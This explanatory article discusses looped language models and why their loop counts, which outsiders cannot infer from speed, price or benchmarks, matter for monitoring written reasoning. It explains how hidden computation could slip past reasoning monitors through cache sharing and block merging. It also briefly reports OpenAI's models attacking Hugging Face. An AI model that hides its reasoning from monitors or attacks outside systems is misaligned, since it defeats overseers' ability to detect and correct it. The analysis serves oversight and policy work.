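
Published weights might not reveal the loop count either. Unless Z.ai added per-step parameters, a file with 78 layers need not contain anything that marks 28 of them as repeated. Z.ai would also have to publish the configuration and code.

### GPT-6 Astra: a loop without a number

The Information reported on 1 September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…*, reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues accused The Information of causing undue alarm. They said that OpenAI had limited its use of looping so that the model's reasoning stays legible. This reply implies that Astra has a loop, but OpenAI has not published a description of the architecture. Pachocki promised more details later.

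OpenAI has not disclosed a loop count. The closest available information is Pachocki's statement that the computation Astra can do without writing anything down is not substantially deeper than GPT-4's. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, and even if it had, the comparison would limit only the total number of layer evaluations, counting repeats. For example, if GPT-4 had 100 layers, an Astra with 120 layer evaluations would fit the statement. It could have 60 layers that run twice, 30 that run four times, or a prelude and coda of 20 layers each around a block of 20 that runs four times.

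### Inferring a count from speed, price and benchmarks

Someone without the weights can still measure how fast a model generates text. Each layer evaluation adds a fixed amount of computation per token, so a model with more evaluations is slower on the same hardware. In *Why is it much slower and much more memory hungry*, a user complained that Nanbeige4.2 was slower than the slightly larger Qwen3.5-4B, and the developers attributed this to the loop and the separate caches. The user could suspect something unusual because both models' sizes are public. Speed alone does not distinguish 44 layers that run once from 22 that run twice or 11 that run four times.

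Even the total number of layer evaluations is hard to infer from speed. According to Z.ai, GLM-5.4 generates up to 200 tokens per second at quiet times and 70 to 80 when demand is high. Demand alone changes the speed by a factor of at least 2.5, while the second pass raises the number of layer evaluations by a factor of only 1.36. Software also affects speed. When Halloran processed 2,048-token prompts in small chunks to save memory, Nanbeige4.2's throughput fell from 267.5 to 158.1 tokens per second with the same weights and the same two passes.

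The total time a task takes is an even worse guide to the loop count. Xataka cites an early independent test in which GLM-5.4 took 431 minutes and Google's Gemini 4 Neon took 109. But GLM-5.4 wrote about 15 times as many tokens, so it was almost four times as fast per token.

If the loop count varies with the input, the variation might be detectable from timing. Z.ai is studying a design that gives difficult tasks more passes than easy ones. Some tokens would then take longer than others, but changes in server load also cause uneven delays. A careful observer might establish that the amount of computation varies, but not how many passes each token gets.

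Price depends less directly on the architecture than speed does. Z.ai charges the same for GLM-5.4 as for its predecessor, despite the extra passes. It charges 8 yuan per million input tokens and 28 yuan per million output tokens, although both kinds of token go through the same 106 layer evaluations. A low price isn't a sign of looping either. Kahn mentions studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computation, but Nanbeige4.2 needs about twice as much computation as an ordinary model with the same number of parameters.

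Benchmark scores don't determine a model's loop count because developers usually change several things at once. Nanbeige4.2's base model scored 63.8 on MMLU-Pro, against 47.6 for the earlier Nanbeige4. The newer model has a loop, but the lab also trained it on more and better text, with more mathematics and code. Small experiments suggest that looped models are better at reasoning than at remembering facts, but additional mathematics and code in the training data could produce the same imbalance.

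Z.ai's model has 28 looped layers and 50 others. Suppose it performed like an ordinary model twice its size, with 156 layers. If the loop accounted for the whole gain, the 28 looped layers would have to be equivalent to 106 ordinary ones, or 3.8 times their number. Under the formula of Schwethelm and colleagues, T iterations multiply a block's effective size by T^0.46, which gives a T of about 18. With hyperconnections the exponent was 0.65, which gives about 8. The model actually uses 2 iterations. The larger error is attributing the whole gain to the loop, though the formula also comes from much smaller models that were looped throughout training.

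Matching both speed and scores wouldn't help much more. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) compares an untied 12-layer model with a looped four-layer block and cautions that using the same number of layer evaluations doesn't make two models equivalent. An observer would have to know how well an untied model with the same depth, data and training would have performed, and nobody outside the company knows that for a closed model.

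OpenMythos is a public guess at the unpublished architecture of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and the model's behavior can't confirm or refute it. If someone trained a looped model on this design and it performed just like Claude Mythos, an untied model might have performed just as well. If it performed worse, the cause could be the training data or the amount of computation. Even identical answers to every prompt would not establish the loop count, because the same function can be divided into iterations in different ways. Information from Anthropic could settle the question.

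### Why the count matters for oversight

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies monitor this text for signs that a model is about to do something unauthorized. The loop count matters for this monitoring because it helps determine how much sequential computation a model can do between written tokens.

Let N be the number of layer evaluations a model performs for each token. At each evaluation, attention reads earlier tokens at the same depth. A result can therefore move to later tokens or greater depths, but it can return to the first evaluation only as a written token. Without writing tokens, the model cannot perform a chain of dependent operations longer than N layer evaluations, however long the text is. This limit is 44 for Nanbeige4.2. A longer calculation has to pass through the text, which a monitor can read, though it may be hard to understand.

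This limit assumes that every pass has its own cache. Raschka describes a way to save memory in Ouro by keeping only the last pass's keys and values during generation. The first pass on a new token then uses results from the last pass on earlier tokens. Because these results return to the first pass without becoming text, the longest hidden chain can grow with every token. Ouro's released code keeps the caches separate by default, as does Nanbeige4.2. An auditor would need to know how the cache works as well as the loop count.

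Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that if the report about Astra was true, OpenAI was apparently crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, pointed to the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's models on the company Hugging Face. Reading the models' written reasoning was one of the few ways investigators could work out what had happened. Several experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies following OpenAI and going further.

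Raschka replies that reusing layers does not suppress written reasoning. It adds hidden computation before the next token, as any additional layer does, and a model that computes more between tokens may need to write fewer of them. The same would happen if OpenAI made the model larger. A comparison of two models supports his point. Nanbeige4.2, which has a loop, performs 44 layer evaluations, fewer than the 64 in Qwen3.8-27B, which has none. The presence of a loop is therefore a poor guide to how much hidden computation a model can do.

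So far, there is little evidence that a second pass replaces much written reasoning. In Z.ai's internal tests, GLM-5.4 used 10% to 14% fewer reasoning tokens on some benchmarks, which the company attributes to computation moving into the loop. But Z.ai admits that the model's reasoning tends to be too long.

Raschka's comparison with larger models leaves out how easily a developer can add iterations. A deeper ordinary model needs more weights and usually a new training run. Z.ai increased the depth of an existing model by 36% with additional training and no new layers. Diminishing returns limit this for now. Nanbeige's third pass added little, and running a model for more loops than it was trained with rarely helps on ordinary text. But Nanbeige's developers say they have since solved the loss spikes, and their next model will run some layers more than twice. Z.ai also plans to make its next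 model both larger and deeper.

Pachocki wrote that OpenAI cares deeply about monitoring written reasoning. He also expects such monitoring to become harder, "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". If he is right, limiting loops would remove only one of the threats to monitoring.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with precise technical specifications. A developer could easily evade a limit on the loop count alone by storing two copies of the block as one larger block, which would halve the count without changing the computation. A limit on N would prevent this if it also covered cache sharing. Checking it would require access to the code and settings the company actually runs, because N can't be determined precisely from speed and price.
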